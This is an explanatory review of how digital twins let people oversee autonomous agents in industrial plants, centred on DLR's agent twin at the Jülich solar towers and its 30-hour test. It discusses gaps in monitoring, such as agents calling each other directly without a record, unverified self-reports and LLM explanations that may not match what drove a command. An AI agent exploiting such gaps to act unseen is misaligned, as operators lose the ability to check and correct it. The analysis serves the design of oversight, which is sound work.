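# Human-centred digital twins and the oversight of autonomous multi-agent industrial systems

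## Digital twins, industrial agents and the forms of human oversight

A digital twin is a model of a physical system, such as a machine or a whole plant. Incoming data keep the model up to date, and people or software can change the system through it. *Introduction to Digital Twins for the Smart Grid* (Liu and David, 2026) traces the idea to the simulators that NASA fed with spacecraft data during the Apollo programme. In the early 2000s Michael Grieves proposed a similar way to track a product through its life, and a 2010 NASA roadmap gave a formal definition. Digital twins are now used for factories, power grids, buildings and greenhouses.

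Some recent designs also place agents in the twin. An agent is software, sometimes with its own hardware, that senses its surroundings, decides and acts towards a goal. Several agents that divide a process and coordinate their work form a multi-agent system. Designers of human-centred twins want people in the plant to be able to see what the agents are doing, ask them for help and stop them. Whether people can do so depends on what the agents may do without asking and on who can notice and object.

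### How a plant fits together

A small, imaginary plant makes liquid detergent in two heated tanks and bottles it on one line. Sensors in each tank measure the temperature, the level and the vibration of the stirrer. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that repeats a short program many times a second, compares the temperature with a set point of 60 °C and opens or closes the steam valve. A separate, dedicated safety controller shuts off the steam at 80 °C, regardless of commands from any other system.

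The operator on shift runs the process from the control room, watching both tanks on the screens of a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system, changing set points and responding to alarms. A database called a historian stores the readings. A manufacturing execution system assigns batches to tanks and issues the recipes, and enterprise resource planning software keeps records of customer orders, stock and purchasing. The PLC works in fractions of a second, while the planning software works over hours and days.

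Most of this already runs without human intervention, and none of it needs an agent. Agents enter mainly in the middle and upper layers, where the work requires combining information from several systems. The trade publication TechTarget describes today's industrial agents as coordinating more than controlling, helping to work out what needs attention, which technician to assign or which part a repair requires. Research prototypes go further and let agents start operations on the equipment.

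Suppose each tank in the detergent plant has an agent, and so does the bottling line. The stirrer bearing in tank 1 begins to vibrate. The tank 1 agent slows the stirrer from 120 to 80 revolutions a minute and offers its next batch to the tank 2 agent, which accepts. The bottling agent then delays a customer's order by forty minutes. Each decision is small, but the customer has to wait, and the slower stirrer may leave a batch badly mixed.

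### Model, shadow and twin

Researchers and vendors use the word "twin" loosely. *Digital Twin in manufacturing* (Kritzinger, Karner and colleagues, 2018) sorts the manufacturing literature by how closely the digital object is connected to the physical one, based on the direction in which data flow automatically between them.

A digital model exchanges no data automatically with the physical system. *Towards a Unifying Reference Model for Digital Twins of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives the example of a car's design drawing on a computer. In the detergent plant, a digital model would be a simulation of tank 1 into which an engineer types the readings. A digital shadow receives data from the physical system automatically but does not act back on it, like a dashboard that shows a car's speed and mileage. In a digital twin, data also flow back, so a change to the digital object changes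 the physical one. *Towards an Asset Administration Shell Maturity Model* (2026), a paper on a standard machine-readable format for describing industrial assets, draws the same distinction in terms of control, with only the twin closing the control loop.

The return flow matters most for oversight. An operator using a digital shadow can see the stirrer slowing down but has to go to another system to speed it up again. With a digital twin, the operator can do both in one place. The return flow also carries the agents' commands to the machine, so it is a natural place to check or stop them.

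Control alone does not make a twin, however. The PLC on tank 1 controls the steam valve, but Liu and David would not call it a twin, because it contains no continuously updated model from which software could work out the tank's present and future state. Monitoring software fails their test because it does not control anything. They also complain mildly that people often label shadows as twins. In 2018, Kritzinger and colleagues found little literature on full twins and more on models and shadows. *Systems of Twinned Systems* (2025) reviews 80 studies in which several twins work together, of which 66 describe fully autonomous twins and 6 describe shadows. The two reviews drew on different literatures, so comparing their figures does not measure growth. The 2025 figures also count research designs, not twins in running plants.

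Liu and David report a classification by David and Bork that separates a twin's ability to act from its permission to act. A "human-supervised" twin can control the system but is not allowed to do so by itself. A "human-actuated" twin has no means of acting where action is needed, so it issues work orders to people. The detergent plant could have both at once, because software can change the speed of a stirrer but a technician has to replace the bearing. Of the 80 studies in the review, 4 describe human-supervised twins and 3 describe human-actuated ones, typically in safety-critical settings.

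Researchers disagree over whether a digital twin must be able to control anything automatically. *Missing Dimensions* (2026) treats automated control as optional, but counts a two-way data link, near-real-time synchronisation, a faithful representation and the ability to reason about the system as essential. It focuses on twins that include people, such as the occupants of a building, whose preferences, privacy and disabilities an optimising program handles badly. It argues that such a twin should offer insights and recommendations and leave the occupants in charge. Both sides want a path back to the physical system, but they disagree over whether software may use that path without a person, which the direction of data flow does not determine.

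### Automated systems, autonomous systems and agents

Xia's University of Stuttgart dissertation, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), distinguishes between "automated" and "autonomous", which are near synonyms in everyday speech. An automation system monitors and controls a process with minimal human input. Within this class, an automaton follows predefined rules in a closed and fully predictable environment. An autonomous system copes with open and partly unpredictable conditions by interpreting the situation and adjusting its behaviour to reach an objective, within a role its designers have given it.

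Autonomy in this sense concerns how a system arrives at an action, not whether anybody must approve it. The PLC is not autonomous, although it moves the steam valve thousands of times a day without anyone's approval. An agent that works out for itself how to deal with a worn bearing is autonomous even if it then waits for the operator's consent.

Agents long predate the current wave of AI, and many follow rules. In *Explainable Human-in-the-loop Dynamic Data-Driven Digital Twins*, Zhang et al. (2022) discuss a warehouse in which each agent adapts its rules poorly because it has only partial knowledge of its surroundings. They propose a digital twin with a view of the whole warehouse, which predicts what would happen under various scenarios and modifies the agents' rules accordingly. They still want people to supervise the twin, since its decisions may be faulty, and they want it to provide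 explanations that help those people spot the faults. Other agents optimise by scoring each option, for example by finishing time plus energy cost, and choosing the best.

An LLM agent makes its decisions using a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots. Xia favours such agents because rule-based systems need manual reconfiguration whenever products, resources or conditions fall outside what their engineers foresaw. The twin supplies current readings from the plant and a description of its components and their functions. Software combines this context and the task with a prompt template, a reusable text that sets out the model's role. The model generates text, often through intermediate steps, and more software converts that text into a structured command. The command calls one of the twin's services, the functions that operate the equipment. For tank 1, the input might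 contain the vibration readings, the list of batches and the instruction to protect the bearing, and the output would be a command to run the stirrer at 80 revolutions.

What a human overseer can inspect beforehand depends on the kind of agent. An engineer can read the rules of a rule-based agent. The engineer can check an optimising agent's objective and constraints but may still be surprised by the resulting schedule. An LLM agent's prompt can also be read, but it does not determine the output, and a slightly reworded request may lead to a different command. Xia's systems achieved high rates of correct commands in case studies and prototypes, but they depended on precise digital descriptions of the equipment and still needed human intervention in safety-critical conditions.

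Product brochures use "agent" for much simpler things. Edwards, Bauer and colleagues (2026) offer a workable test in *Agentic AI in Engineering and Manufacturing*. Workflow automation runs a fixed sequence of steps, and a copilot makes suggestions when a person asks for them. An agent chooses which tools to use, and in what order, to pursue an objective.

The agent's relation to the twin also matters to the operator. *Agentic Digital Twins* (2026) describes a range that runs from outside agents that use the twin as a tool, through twins that adjust the parameters of their own model, to arrangements in which agency arises from the coupling of twin and physical system. If software inside the twin revises the model of tank 1, it also changes the information the operator uses to judge the agents.

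### Prior approval, supervision, and goals and limits set in advance

Under prior approval, an agent acts only after a person accepts its proposal. The tank 1 agent proposes on the operator's screen to slow the stirrer, move the next batch to tank 2 and deliver forty minutes late. The operator can refuse the plan, change it or telephone the maintenance technician before deciding. The bearing continues to wear while the proposal waits, so if the operator is busy with an alarm elsewhere, the delay has the same effect as a decision to keep the stirrer at full speed.

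Supervision lets the agents act at once while a person monitors them and can intervene. The operator now finds the stirrer already turning at 80 revolutions and the batch already reassigned. How much the operator can undo depends on whether the action is physically reversible and how soon they intervene. The stirrer can return to its old speed within seconds. A click cancels the batch transfer until the raw materials enter tank 2, but after that nobody can take them out again. Supervision therefore gives the operator real control over slow or reversible actions and very little over the rest. It also relies on the operator noticing what the agents have done, which gets harder with every additional agent.

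A person can also set goals and limits in advance and leave the choices within them to the agents. A process engineer might specify that orders should leave by six in the evening, that the liquid must stay between 55 and 65 °C and that the stirrer must never drop below 70 revolutions per minute. The engineer then knows which options are open to the agents but not which one they will choose. If the agents slow the stirrer, the operator may read about it in the shift log or never hear of it. The engineer or the operator, if authorised, can tighten the limits for the next decision, but this one stands. If nobody set a rule for mixing quality at low speed, the agents could produce a bad batch while staying within every limit.

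Under prior approval and supervision, the operator on shift is responsible for oversight. Once the agents work within preset limits, much of that responsibility moves to whoever wrote the limits for the company that runs the plant. That person may not be on duty when the agents act, and the operator who is may not know why the limits were chosen.

A plant can use different forms of oversight for different actions. It could let the agents vary the stirrer speed within limits, put batch transfers under human supervision and require approval before the agents delay any customer's delivery. It would be sensible to base the choice more on how quickly an action takes effect and whether anyone can reverse it than on which agent proposes it.

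The usual terms for human oversight are used inconsistently. Many writers call prior approval "human in the loop" and supervision "human on the loop", but Zhang et al. use "human in the loop" for people who supervise and intervene. David and Bork's "human-supervised" twin may not act by itself at all, which makes it closer to prior approval than to supervision as described here.

### Stages and levels of automation

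Human-factors researchers studied how to divide labour between people and machines long before LLM agents existed. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It distinguishes four stages of a task: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. For decisions, the paper uses a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank had devised earlier, and the forms of oversight fit this scale reasonably well.

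| Level | What the computer does | Form of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | None needed: the person decides and acts |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a few, or one | None needed: the person decides, with advice |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Prior approval |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Between prior approval and supervision |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Supervision |
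| 8–9 | Acts, and informs the person only on request or at its own discretion | Mostly goals and limits set in advance |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the person | None while the system runs |

The stages of automation are at least as useful as the levels. In the detergent plant, the sensors collect the vibration readings and the agent diagnoses a worn bearing without human involvement, so the first two stages are highly automated whichever form of oversight the company picks. Prior approval limits automation only at the decision stage, so an operator who approves slowing the stirrer still relies on a diagnosis that no person made. A person may carry out the last stage entirely, as when the technician replaces the bearing.

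The operator's veto at level 6 is not always an effective safeguard. If the operator is away from the screen for the whole countdown, the plant behaves as it would at level 7. The same setting can therefore amount to prior approval on a quiet night but to much weaker oversight during a disturbance.

The scale describes only the moment of decision. People set limits on a system hours or months earlier, and a system at level 8 may have tight limits or none. The scale also covers only one computer and one person sharing one decision. When the operator approves the slower stirrer, the tank 2 and bottling agents may rearrange their own work in response without anyone's approval.

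Models built on human information processing also may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, a point on which Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber in a reply to him. They also agree that the field should move from constrained, artificial situations towards real operating environments. The scale is still a good way to state what a system permits, but a poor basis for assuming that an operator at level 7 will catch a mistake. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves warned that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it. The operator who used to adjust stirrers and now watches agents do it is an example.

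### Human-centred design and Industry 5.0

Human-centred design starts from a system's future users, their tasks and their working conditions, and involves those users in the design. Designers test each version with them and revise it until it suits the work.

Industry 4.0, the earlier programme of factory digitalisation, aimed, in Xia's summary, for digitalised and interoperable production in order to gain efficiency, flexibility and end-to-end data integration. Industry 5.0, a term the European Commission promotes, keeps the technology and adds the aims of making industry sustainable, resilient and human-centric. As Liu and David describe it, automation takes over repetitive and monotonous tasks, workers play an active part in decisions, and the digital twin connects people with the various technologies. This description states a purpose but leaves the designer to choose the mechanism.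 A plant could be called human-centric if an operator approves every batch transfer, or if agents act on their own within limits that operators helped to write.

### Agents in production in 2026

Researchers who ask companies what they run find few agents working on their own. A TechTarget article that warns buyers against vendors' talk of "digital co-workers" refers to a 2026 qualitative study of industrial adoption. This is very probably *Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026), which reports the same barriers as the article. The paper draws on interviews with 16 practitioners from 12 companies and places each company on a scale from 0, where individuals use LLM tools privately, to 5, where agents monitor, repair and regenerate software by themselves.

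Seven companies were at level 1, using assistants for jobs such as writing and debugging code. Four were at level 2, where an agent handles one bounded task such as code review or fault analysis. One was at level 3, where several agents pass subtasks to one another. None reported production use at level 4 or 5. At levels 2 and 3, people still had to verify or evaluate the output, and one safety-regulated company required two evaluators for code review. This arrangement resembles prior approval and, like it, makes review a bottleneck as output grows.

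In four of the companies, experiments were more advanced than regular practice. At one of these, which works under safety regulation, agents broke down malfunction scenarios, assessed their severity and drew up a table of requirements. The company could not use this pipeline for safety-related work because such work requires documented limits on a tool's behaviour, and the agents' varying output made it impossible to set any. The participants also had difficulty with scattered information, proprietary material that the models handled badly, and confidentiality rules that kept data out of the more capable cloud models.

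These findings concern software development inside industrial firms, and nobody in the study let an agent control physical equipment such as a stirrer. The researchers also recruited through professional networks that favoured people already interested in AI, so the sample probably makes industry as a whole look more engaged with AI than it is.

Edwards and colleagues held 33 interviews at 28 companies: 6 large enterprises, 14 small and medium-sized ones, 5 AI developers and 3 makers of engineering software. Most of the companies were not deploying fully autonomous agents. Their systems ranged from predefined automation to "bounded autonomy", in which an agent works within a narrowly defined workflow, a person validates the result and the agent carries no engineering accountability. The interviewees blamed the models less than conditions in their own companies, above all fragmented data,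 strict security and regulatory requirements, and old software that gives other programs little access.

Both studies are qualitative and neither sample is random, so they cannot be used to estimate what share of plants lets agents change set points. In both, a person usually checks the result, whereas most published designs for connected twins assume full autonomy.

The people who check an agent's work also need training. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports on two days in industry with engineers who program industrial robots, a group that earlier evaluations of LLMs in automation had left out. Experience with AI mattered more than experience with robots for using the agent successfully. The paper advises smaller firms to teach their engineers when to delegate to an agent and when to change the code by hand, and to give them time to learn.

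## How a digital twin shows people what agents are doing

To supervise agents, an operator first needs a way to see them. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has built a digital twin for this purpose and tested it at a solar thermal plant in Jülich, Germany. *From Automation to Autonomy* (Miadowicz, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this twin, which records which tasks each agent can do, how to call on it and which step it is carrying out. Operators can read these records, start and stop the agents' work through the twin's screens, and receive a message when something goes wrong.

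### Why a twin of the equipment is not enough

A twin of the detergent plant's equipment would show the stirrer in tank 1 slowing down. The operator could not tell from this whether the tank 1 agent had slowed it to spare the bearing, a colleague had changed the set point or the motor was failing. Each case needs a different response. A longer chain of decisions is even harder to trace back. The customer's delivery, for example, is late because of a bearing in a tank that the bottling agent does not control.

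Miadowicz and colleagues say they put agents into the digital twin because a twin that represents only the equipment mostly shows the effects of the agents' decisions and leaves out the agents themselves. This omission matters less in a conventional plant, where the automation follows fixed rules. Agents often communicate through custom interfaces or special agent languages that operators do not normally see.

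Earlier research mostly used the twin to let agents read sensors and operate machines, or used agents to build a better twin, but a few projects represented the agents themselves. In 2012, Ferreira and colleagues presented a tool that displayed each agent's hardware resources, skills and performance, but people could use it only to monitor the agents, not to work with them. The European project MAS4AI had records for workers as well as agents, whereas DLR's twin has no records for people.

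### Two agents at a solar tower

About 2,000 movable mirrors at Jülich concentrate sunlight on a receiver at the top of a tower. The site covers around ten hectares and has two towers, the larger of which is a working power plant, according to DLR's *Solar Towers Jülich*. The plant turns the heat into electricity or supplies it to industrial processes, and a heat store keeps the supply going when there is little sun.

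Two agents share the work. The planning agent, which DLR calls the operation management agent, decides how the plant should run over the day. It feeds weather forecasts, current measurements, the demand for heat or electricity and the condition of the plant's components into a simplified model of the plant. From this it calculates when to start and stop, when to generate power and when to store heat, and what temperature and mass flow to aim for. (Mass flow is the amount of heat-carrying fluid that passes through the receiver per second.)

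DLR's operation control agent tries to meet those targets. It uses data from an infrared camera, a second camera that measures how the concentrated light falls on the receiver, a sunlight sensor and the plant's control systems. It works out the best operating point and adjusts the mirrors and the equipment in the tower. If a cloud shades part of the field, the agent tries to stabilise the temperature. Both agents work from measurements and numerical targets, and Miadowicz and colleagues do not present either as an LLM agent.

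Before the twin was introduced, operators could see little of what the two agents did. The agents wrote software logs in separate places, and each had its own interface, such as the one through which the planning agent delivered its plan. The control room screens showed whether temperatures and set points were within the permitted range, but not whether an agent was running, what it was working on or how well it was doing. An operator at Jülich was therefore much like one who sees the stirrer slow down and has to guess why.

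### What an agent's record contains

DLR structures each agent's record according to the Asset Administration Shell (AAS), a standard format for describing an industrial asset that both people and software can read. The AAS of a pump might give its manufacturer, markings and outputs. The format divides this information into submodels, each on one subject. It also gives every concept a globally unique identifier, so that software from different suppliers can match data about the same property.

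Companies first used the AAS for physical equipment. Nikolova and Rongen (2023), in *Modelling Agents in Industry 4.0 Applications Using Asset Administration Shell*, argue that software agents are assets too, like the machines they control. A machine may stay in place for decades, while companies keep updating and adding software, so connections between programs can multiply quickly. However, the standard submodels do not quite fit software. A planning algorithm has no CE marking, the European conformity mark found on machinery, but its maintainers need to know its version and programming language.

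Nikolova and Rongen proposed grouping each agent's information by meaning, so that different agents could reuse the same submodels. Every agent has submodels for its documentation, its connections (including its status) and its capabilities, and others cover its task, its resources and its results. For a factory's planning agent, these others might hold the current orders, the staff's shifts and the new production plan. Nikolova and Rongen had also considered sorting the information into inputs, outputs and a description. That would suit a programmer working with a single agent, but the submodels would not be reusable because a planning agent's inputs have little in common with those of a quality inspection agent. The scheme was still a proposal when they published it, and they intended to test it on eight types of agent.

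In the preprint of *From Automation to Autonomy*, Miadowicz, Kuhl and colleagues (2025) use a leaner record with two submodels. One lists the agent's capabilities, which are the tasks it can accomplish. The other lists its skills, which are the executable functions that carry out those tasks. An explicit link connects each capability to the skills it needs. The control agent has three capabilities: starting operation, stopping operation and defining the target parameters. Starting operation uses skills for starting the plant, heating up the receiver, running at the target temperature and stabilising the temperature. The planning agent has one capability, planning the operation, with separate skills for the schedule, the strategy and the parameters.

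Part of a skill's entry stays the same until the agent's developers change it, and part of it changes while the agent works. For the tank 1 agent in the detergent plant, a record on this pattern could look like this:

| Part of the record | Possible entry | Changes during work? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Protect the stirrer bearing | No |
| Skill | Set the stirrer speed | No |
| Required input | Speed in revolutions per minute | No |
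| Expected output | Speed reached | No |
| Endpoint | Network address for calling the agent | No |
| Timeout | 30 seconds | No |
| Execution state | Running | Yes |
| Result | 80 revolutions per minute | Yes |

With this record, the operator can see that an agent is slowing the stirrer and that the motor is probably sound. The timeout helps the operator tell a slow action from a stuck one. If the state is still "running" after 30 seconds, something has gone wrong. The record also includes the endpoint, which is the address other software can use to call the agent.

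Listing capabilities and skills separately gives the operator two levels of detail. An operator who wants to start the plant can look for an agent with that capability without knowing the steps. If the start-up fails, the skills show whether it failed while the receiver was heating up or later, while the agent was trying to hold the temperature.

Other standards could hold the same information, but DLR chose the AAS because it explicitly supports capabilities and skills, and because companies that already use it to describe their machines can also use it for agents. The open-source broker that DLR uses to manage the records requires another data standard, NGSI-LD, so the Jülich records follow the AAS structure but are written in NGSI-LD's form. Software exists for importing AAS data into such a system, but Miadowicz and colleagues knew of no open-source tool for exporting it. A company that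 wanted to read these records with its existing AAS software would have to write a converter, which the researchers expect to be fairly easy.

### The five services

The twin consists of five services that store the records and make them available.

The database stores descriptions of the agents and data about their work. At Jülich, one database holds live values and another holds past values, which could also be used in later audits.

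Agents and people read and write records through the broker. They can also subscribe to a value, and the broker then notifies them or triggers an action whenever the value changes. The broker checks that data fit the AAS structure before storing them.

The visualisation service turns the records into dashboards. One dashboard at Jülich shows the control agent's target temperature and mass flow, the number of mirrors in use and a coloured timeline of the agent's skills, with orange for heating up and red for stabilising the temperature. Another shows the day's plan, with start and stop times, hourly targets, and when the plant should produce or store heat. An operator who sees red on the timeline knows the control agent is dealing with a disturbance, and can check the sky or the sunlight sensor for a likely cause.

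The alerting service sends messages, such as e-mails, when a rule applies. People can write rules for failed executions, timeouts or agents whose states contradict each other. Operators can also ask for a message when a new plan is available. The service can only report events that someone has written a rule for, so its usefulness depends heavily on how well the rule writers know the process.

Operators find and use agents through the agent directory. It displays the agents' records, accepts input values and lets the operator start or stop a capability. The broker, by contrast, mainly serves other software.

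DLR connected its agents to the twin by attaching a small program, the agent proxy, to each one, so it did not have to rewrite them. The proxy registers the agent, passes its updates to the twin and gives other software a uniform way to call it. This is convenient for a plant with agents from several suppliers, some of them old, but the twin receives only what the proxy can get out of the agent.

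### From registration to supervision

Miadowicz and colleagues describe three workflows: registration, collaboration and supervision.

An agent registers when its developers first install it and again whenever they release a new version. It writes its capabilities, skills and other details into the twin, where people and other agents can then find it. It can also unregister, or withdraw some of its services if they are unavailable or no longer wanted. Registration matters for oversight because, as Miadowicz, Kuhl and colleagues (2026) point out in the conference talk *Solar Energy Autopilot*, the set of agents in a plant changes as the plant moves towards autonomy, and responsibilities may have to change while it is running. An operator returning from two weeks' leave could check the directory for new agents.

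To start a collaboration, an agent or a person searches the twin for agents with a particular capability, such as scheduling a production task or testing a product's quality, and receives the details needed to call them. The caller can then start the capability at once or set up a subscription that will start it when a certain event occurs. No programmer has to connect the two agents beforehand, so the operator cannot tell from a fixed diagram which agents will work together on a given day and has to follow the collaboration in the twin.

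Supervision takes place while the agents work. When the control agent receives a call to start the plant, it carries out the necessary skills and updates its record after each step. Each update refreshes the dashboards and triggers a check of the alert rules. The agent reports the final result after the last step. If a skill fails, the twin can either notify the agent, which may adapt and try again, or prompt the operator to step in. The operator can change the target values, repeat a failed capability after correcting the cause, or abort the agents' work and run the plant by hand.

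### Direct calls and calls through the twin

Agents can call each other in two ways, which leave different traces. Miadowicz and colleagues name the two ways after digital shadows and digital twins, but apply the distinction to the link between an agent and its record rather than between a machine and its model.

In the shadow pattern, agents call each other directly, and data flow only from the agents to the twin. For example, to hand over a batch, the tank 1 agent sends a request to the tank 2 agent's endpoint, and the tank 2 agent updates its record as it works.

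In the twin pattern, the tank 1 agent changes a value in the twin, for example by entering tank 2 as the batch's new destination. A subscription detects the change and calls the tank 2 agent. Data flow in both directions, because a change to the twin now causes an action.

| | Direct call | Call through the twin |
|---|---|---|
| On record before the action | Nothing, unless the calling agent reports its request | The changed value |
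| On record during the action | The called agent's updates | The called agent's updates |
| If the called agent never responds | Possibly no trace of the request | The value remains, with no action to match it |
| If the broker fails | Agents that know each other's endpoints can continue, unseen | New calls stop |

Miadowicz and colleagues see advantages in both direct calls and calls through the twin. Direct calls keep the agents more independent of the broker and need less communication. Calls through the twin keep the record more reliably consistent with the agents' behaviour, because the record changes first. Calls through the twin seem clearly better for oversight, because the operator can compare what one agent requested with what another did, and the request exists at least briefly before the action.

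Without services that verify identities and restrict access, an operator may be unable to tell who changed a value in the twin. For example, the planning agent, a colleague or an intruder could have entered a new target temperature. Miadowicz and colleagues mention such services only as possible additions to the design.

It is not clear which pattern DLR used at Jülich. In the main text of the published paper, Miadowicz and colleagues state that the agents followed the twin pattern. The planning agent stored its plan in the twin, and subscriptions then triggered the control agent to start, stop or adopt new targets. But in the caption to the workflow diagram in the appendix, they state that the agents collaborated through the shadow pattern. In the preprint, they had described a mixture in which the planning agent called the control agent directly to start and stop the plant, while changes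 to the target values went through the twin.

The main text has the most detailed account and is perhaps the best guide to the final system, but the test results do not establish whether the planning agent sent the start command through the twin or called the control agent directly. If the command went through the twin, investigators could find the planned start time after an accident in a record made before the mirrors moved. Otherwise, they would depend on what the two agents had reported about the call.

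### The operator's role before and after

Before DLR connected the agents, the planning agent sent its plan to the operator as a recommendation. The operator decided whether and how to follow it, then configured the control agent with the chosen targets, and had to configure it again if conditions changed. The control agent did a good deal by itself, but it could not act on a new plan until the operator had entered the settings.

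In the new arrangement, according to the main text, a timer regularly calls the planning agent, which calculates a plan and stores it in the twin. At the planned start time, a subscription calls the control agent, and the plant starts up. Whenever the planning agent revises the targets, another subscription passes them on. The agents can now carry out the whole process of producing heat without the operator's prior approval. The operator supervises them by watching the dashboards, receiving alerts and intervening if necessary.

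The operator can now see much more of what the agents are doing, but is no longer guaranteed a chance to stop a bad plan. Suppose the weather forecast is wrong and the planning agent sets a start time an hour too early. Previously, the plan had to go through a person, who might have noticed the clouds. Now it takes effect unless somebody objects. Operators can subscribe to an alert for new plans. With the alert, the system is at about level 7 on the scale of Parasuraman and colleagues, where it acts and informs the person. Without it, operators have to look for the plan on a dashboard, which is closer to level 8.

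Operators also have more time to object to some decisions than to others. If a plan is stored at 7:00 for a 9:30 start, the operator has two and a half hours to examine it. A target temperature revised at midday takes effect almost immediately, so the operator can only correct it afterwards.

A plant can use the framework and still require prior approval. The subscription that calls the control agent could notify the operator instead, who could inspect the plan on the dashboard and then start the control agent from the directory. The operator would keep the right to decide and have better information than before. DLR introduced the improved view and the automatic link together, but a plant can adopt the first without the second. As with preset limits, responsibility for the automatic link lies mainly with whoever decided that a plan needs no approval.

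There are economic reasons for that choice. DLR's *Operation and digitalisation* includes lower labour costs among the aims of its research on operating solar thermal plants. Manual configuration and careful supervision both take up working time. A company that expects to save on configuration may be tempted to save on supervision as well, and dashboards are of little use if nobody has time to look at them.

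DLR has since made the twin part of a larger system called SOLEA. *Solar Energy Autopilot (SOLEA)* (Miadowicz, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system's agents plan the day, start and shut down the Jülich plant, and regulate the light on the receiver and the outlet temperature in changing weather. It also reports substantially lower costs and very robust operation. In a July announcement of an award for the system, DLR (2026) describes the human role as having shifted from active control to supervision and targeted intervention. These are the developers' own assessments of a system at their own research plant, and DLR still plans long-term tests and trials at other sites.

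### Thirty hours of operation

Miadowicz and colleagues tested the twin for 30 hours while the two agents ran the heat production process and operators monitored them, occasionally calling on an agent themselves. They first checked whether the twin had the twelve functions they wanted. All were available, including dashboards, alerts and a way for operators to stop an agent's work. This check does not show how long operators take to realise they need the stop function, or whether they find it quickly under pressure.

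Requests to read or write data took about 40 milliseconds on average, and 95% took less than 50. Miadowicz and colleagues compare this with a limit of 100 milliseconds, which they say is commonly accepted for real-time monitoring and control in many industrial processes. The load was light, at several hundred interactions an hour, or very roughly one every ten seconds. They did not examine in detail how much the delay varies or whether it would meet stricter requirements. The plant's PLCs still handle fast, safety-critical control.

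They also write that both operators and agents can now react within tens of milliseconds. This is plausible for the agents, but the figure measures how fast the twin answers a request. A person needs seconds or minutes to notice a change, understand it and decide what to do. Supervision depends on this human delay, which the test did not measure.

No errors occurred during the 30 hours, which is encouraging but compatible with a fairly high failure rate. If failures occur at a constant rate of *r* per hour, the probability of seeing none in 30 hours is e^(−30*r*), which is 5% when *r* is about 0.1. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.1 failures an hour, or one every ten hours. To bring the bound down to one failure in 1,000 hours, DLR would need about 3,000 hours without a failure, or about ten months of operation at ten hours a day.

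Assuming a constant failure rate is also optimistic, because failures tend to come in unusual conditions, and 30 hours can include only a few start-ups and a limited range of weather. Miadowicz and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed rare errors and unusual agent behaviour. They report no test of whether operators would notice a deliberately induced agent failure. The twin ran on five servers with three copies of its services, so it should survive some hardware faults, but the test did not show this.

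Miadowicz and colleagues compared the twin with the plant's earlier setup, in which the agents were largely opaque. Almost any organised display of the agents' states would have been an improvement. They found no other framework with similar aims and comparable data, so the test cannot show whether operators need this kind of twin or would do equally well with a simple dashboard fed from the agents' logs. Some of the evaluation is also rather loose. The summary table still has an "X" where the number of entities and fields in the data model should be.

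Miadowicz and colleagues did not test usability or security, although an operator's ability to supervise depends on both, and their study involved no more than two agents. An operator can follow nearly every exchange between two agents but would certainly have more to read with fifty. The dashboards might also be slower, and the agents might affect one another in unforeseen ways. The test supports the claim that such a twin can work in a real plant, but it provides almost no evidence about how well people supervise with it.

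### What the record leaves out

Suppose the planning agent lowers the target temperature at two in the afternoon. The operator can see the new target on the dashboard, and the control agent's record shows that it is adjusting the plant, but neither shows why the target changed. The planning agent may have received a forecast of clouds, the demand for heat may have fallen, or a sensor may have given a false reading. The operator can tell which agent acted, but it is hard to judge whether the decision was right without knowing the reason for it.

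To address this gap, Miadowicz and colleagues suggest that a further submodel could describe an agent's reasoning based on the belief-desire-intention model, an established way of designing agents. For the planning agent, it might record a belief (clouds will arrive at three), a desire (keep the heat supply steady) and an intention (fill the heat store first). Their study did not cover this extension or a submodel for documents that would explain the agents to operators.

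Such an extension would be easier for some agents than for others. A rule-based agent could record which rule it applied, and an optimising agent could record the scores of its best few options. An LLM agent could produce a fluent explanation for any command, but the explanation would also be generated text and might not match what led to the command.

The record also depends on what the agents report about themselves. An agent's developers decide which of its functions to list as skills, so an operator may never see a step that the developers left out. An agent can unintentionally report something false. For example, the tank 1 agent might report 80 revolutions a minute because it sent that command, although the motor never responded. The broker would accept the report because it checks only the structure of the data, not whether they are true.

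Alerts catch some of these problems. A timeout rule would reveal an agent that had stopped responding, and a rule on contradictory states would reveal two agents whose reports conflicted. Neither rule would detect a false report that was consistent with the rest of the record.

To find such an error, the operator has to compare the agent's report with a measurement from another source. In the detergent plant, this could be a speed sensor on the stirrer connected directly to the control room. The twin of the equipment could not show who had made a decision, but it is essential here because it shows whether the decision had the reported effect. The two sources must be independent, however. At Jülich, the control agent relies on the plant's cameras and sensors, so a faulty infrared camera could mislead both the agent and an operator who uses that camera to check the agent.

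Communication between agents is harder to check. Under the shadow pattern, agents can exchange requests that neither of them reports, and even the twin pattern does not prevent them from also calling each other directly. Ferreira and colleagues built a tool that used "sniffers", programs that listen in on traffic between other programs. A sniffer can detect messages that agents don't report, but only on the connections it monitors. An agent that never registers with the twin does not appear in the directory, so a company that wants a complete list of agents has to compare the directory with the software running on its servers.

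## How workers are represented in the twin and share tasks with agents

The directory in DLR's twin lists agents but no people, so an agent that needs a bearing replaced cannot use it to find a technician. Other projects include workers in the twin, which lets software match a job to someone with the right training or slow a machine when someone comes too close. Software can also assign work and monitor the people doing it, so it matters who took part in the design and what workers can refuse.

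### Designing a twin with its users

ISO 9241-210, the international standard on human-centred design for interactive systems, divides design into four activities: studying the context of use, specifying what users need, producing a design and evaluating it against those needs. If the design falls short, the designers go back to the activity that needs correcting.

At the detergent plant, the designers might sit in on a few night shifts and find that one operator watches both tanks while answering the telephone. They could then require that the operator be able to tell within ten seconds which agent changed the stirrer speed. Next, they would design a screen and time several operators using it during a simulated bearing fault. The trial at Jülich did not include such a test with operators.

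The context can differ even between people with similar jobs. In the interviews behind *Enhancing Situation Awareness of Construction Managers using Human-centered Digital Twins*, managers of off-site production needed displays that let them move from an overview to fine detail, while managers of on-site assembly needed real-time displays for quick checks back and forth.
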